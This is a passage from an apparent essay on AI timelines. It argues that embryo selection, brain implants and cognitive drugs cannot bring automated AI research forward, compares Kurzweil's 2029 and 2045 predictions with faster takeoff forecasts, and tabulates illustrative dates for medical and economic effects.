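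The timing of embryo selection matters more than the size of its benefit. A child from an embryo selected in January 2027 would be born that autumn, turn 22 in 2049 and perhaps finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. Better genetic prediction might make the child more capable but wouldn't shorten childhood. Some scientists hope to fit several generations of selection into a few years by making eggs and sperm from stem cells, but the children born at the end of that process would still have to grow up.

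Embryo selection therefore can't affect a forecast for the 2020s, 2030s or most of the 2040s. It would come too late to have much effect even for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median for AGI was 2050, but it could matter to someone who doesn't expect AI to automate research until well after that.

Brain-computer interfaces could help people who are already adults. So far they have mainly let paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, by reading signals from the parts of the brain that control movement. A faster connection to a computer wouldn't speed up a researcher much. If reading and typing took up a fifth of the working day and an implant made them instantaneous, the researcher would work only 1.25 times as fast.

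To do much more, an implant would have to improve memory or reasoning. That would require reading from and writing to far more neurons than current devices can, interpreting activity that differs from person to person, and working for years without damaging the brain. The implant in Neuralink's first human patient had 1,024 electrodes, while a brain has about 86 billion neurons. Healthy researchers would also have to accept brain surgery, and regulators would want long safety trials first.

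There is a more basic reason to doubt that brain implants could bring automated research forward. If a computer outside the skull supplied the extra reasoning, it would already be running AI good enough to help with research, and a company could use that AI without connecting it to anyone's brain.

Drugs that improve concentration are a more modest possibility. Amodei thinks scientists will find many that are better than caffeine or modafinil, but he expects powerful AI to come first and lead to these discoveries. His forecast therefore doesn't treat human enhancement as a way to reach powerful AI.

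### Kurzweil's forecast of gradual merging

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that AI will reach human level by 2029, but he expects people to change more slowly. He expects them to begin merging with AI in the 2030s, through microscopic devices that connect the brain to remote computers. By 2045, he expects this merging to have multiplied human intelligence enormously, a change he calls the Singularity. Kurzweil gave the 2029 and 2045 dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he describes a millionfold increase in intelligence.

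Kurzweil gets his dates mainly by extrapolating the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially at a fairly steady rate for many decades. His two dates are 16 years apart. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, superintelligence arrives only about a year after automated coding, mostly because AI replacing the researchers speeds up progress.

Much of this difference arises because the 2045 date applies to people as well as AI. A millionfold increase in 16 years requires 20 doublings, or one about every ten months. At recent growth rates, chip performance per dollar would rise only about 600-fold in those 16 years, but effective compute would grow a millionfold in under five and a half years.

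Effective compute isn't a measure of intelligence, so this comparison is rough. But if AI reached human level in 2029 and the trend continued, AI would have had its millionfold increase in computation by the mid-2030s. People would take longer to catch up because they would have to wait for devices safe to put in their brains. If trials began in 2032 and took seven years, the first devices would be available in 2039, leaving six years for them to spread. If the first two designs failed at the end of their trials, a third couldn't reach the public until 2053.

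Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 now looks much less radical, and several forecasters expect comparable AI sooner. This is some evidence that extrapolating computing power was a sensible way to predict progress in AI. It barely supports his prediction of a singularity in 2045, which also requires a series of medical advances that cheaper chips won't necessarily bring.

### Which dates depend on biology

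Automating AI research doesn't require advances in biology, because the experiments run on chips and don't involve growing cells or recruiting patients. The forecasts for an Automated Coder, a Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI could stay the same even if every drug trial failed for the next ten years.

The table shows what might follow if AI able to do almost all research arrived at the start of 2028. The dates are illustrations based on the assumptions above.

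| Event | Main source of delay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patients get the first drug from this AI, after trials as short as Amodei hopes | Biology and regulation | Mid-2029 |
| World output reaches eight times its 2028 level | Building robots, power plants and factories | 2034 |
| Patients get the first drug from this AI, after seven years of trials and approval | Biology and regulation | Mid-2035 |
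| Medicine completes 50 to 100 years of progress | Biology and regulation | 2033 to 2038 |
| Children from embryos selected in 2028 start research careers | Growing up | 2050s |

If the AI arrived five years later, every date except the last would be about five years later too. A slow cancer trial would delay only the medical dates.
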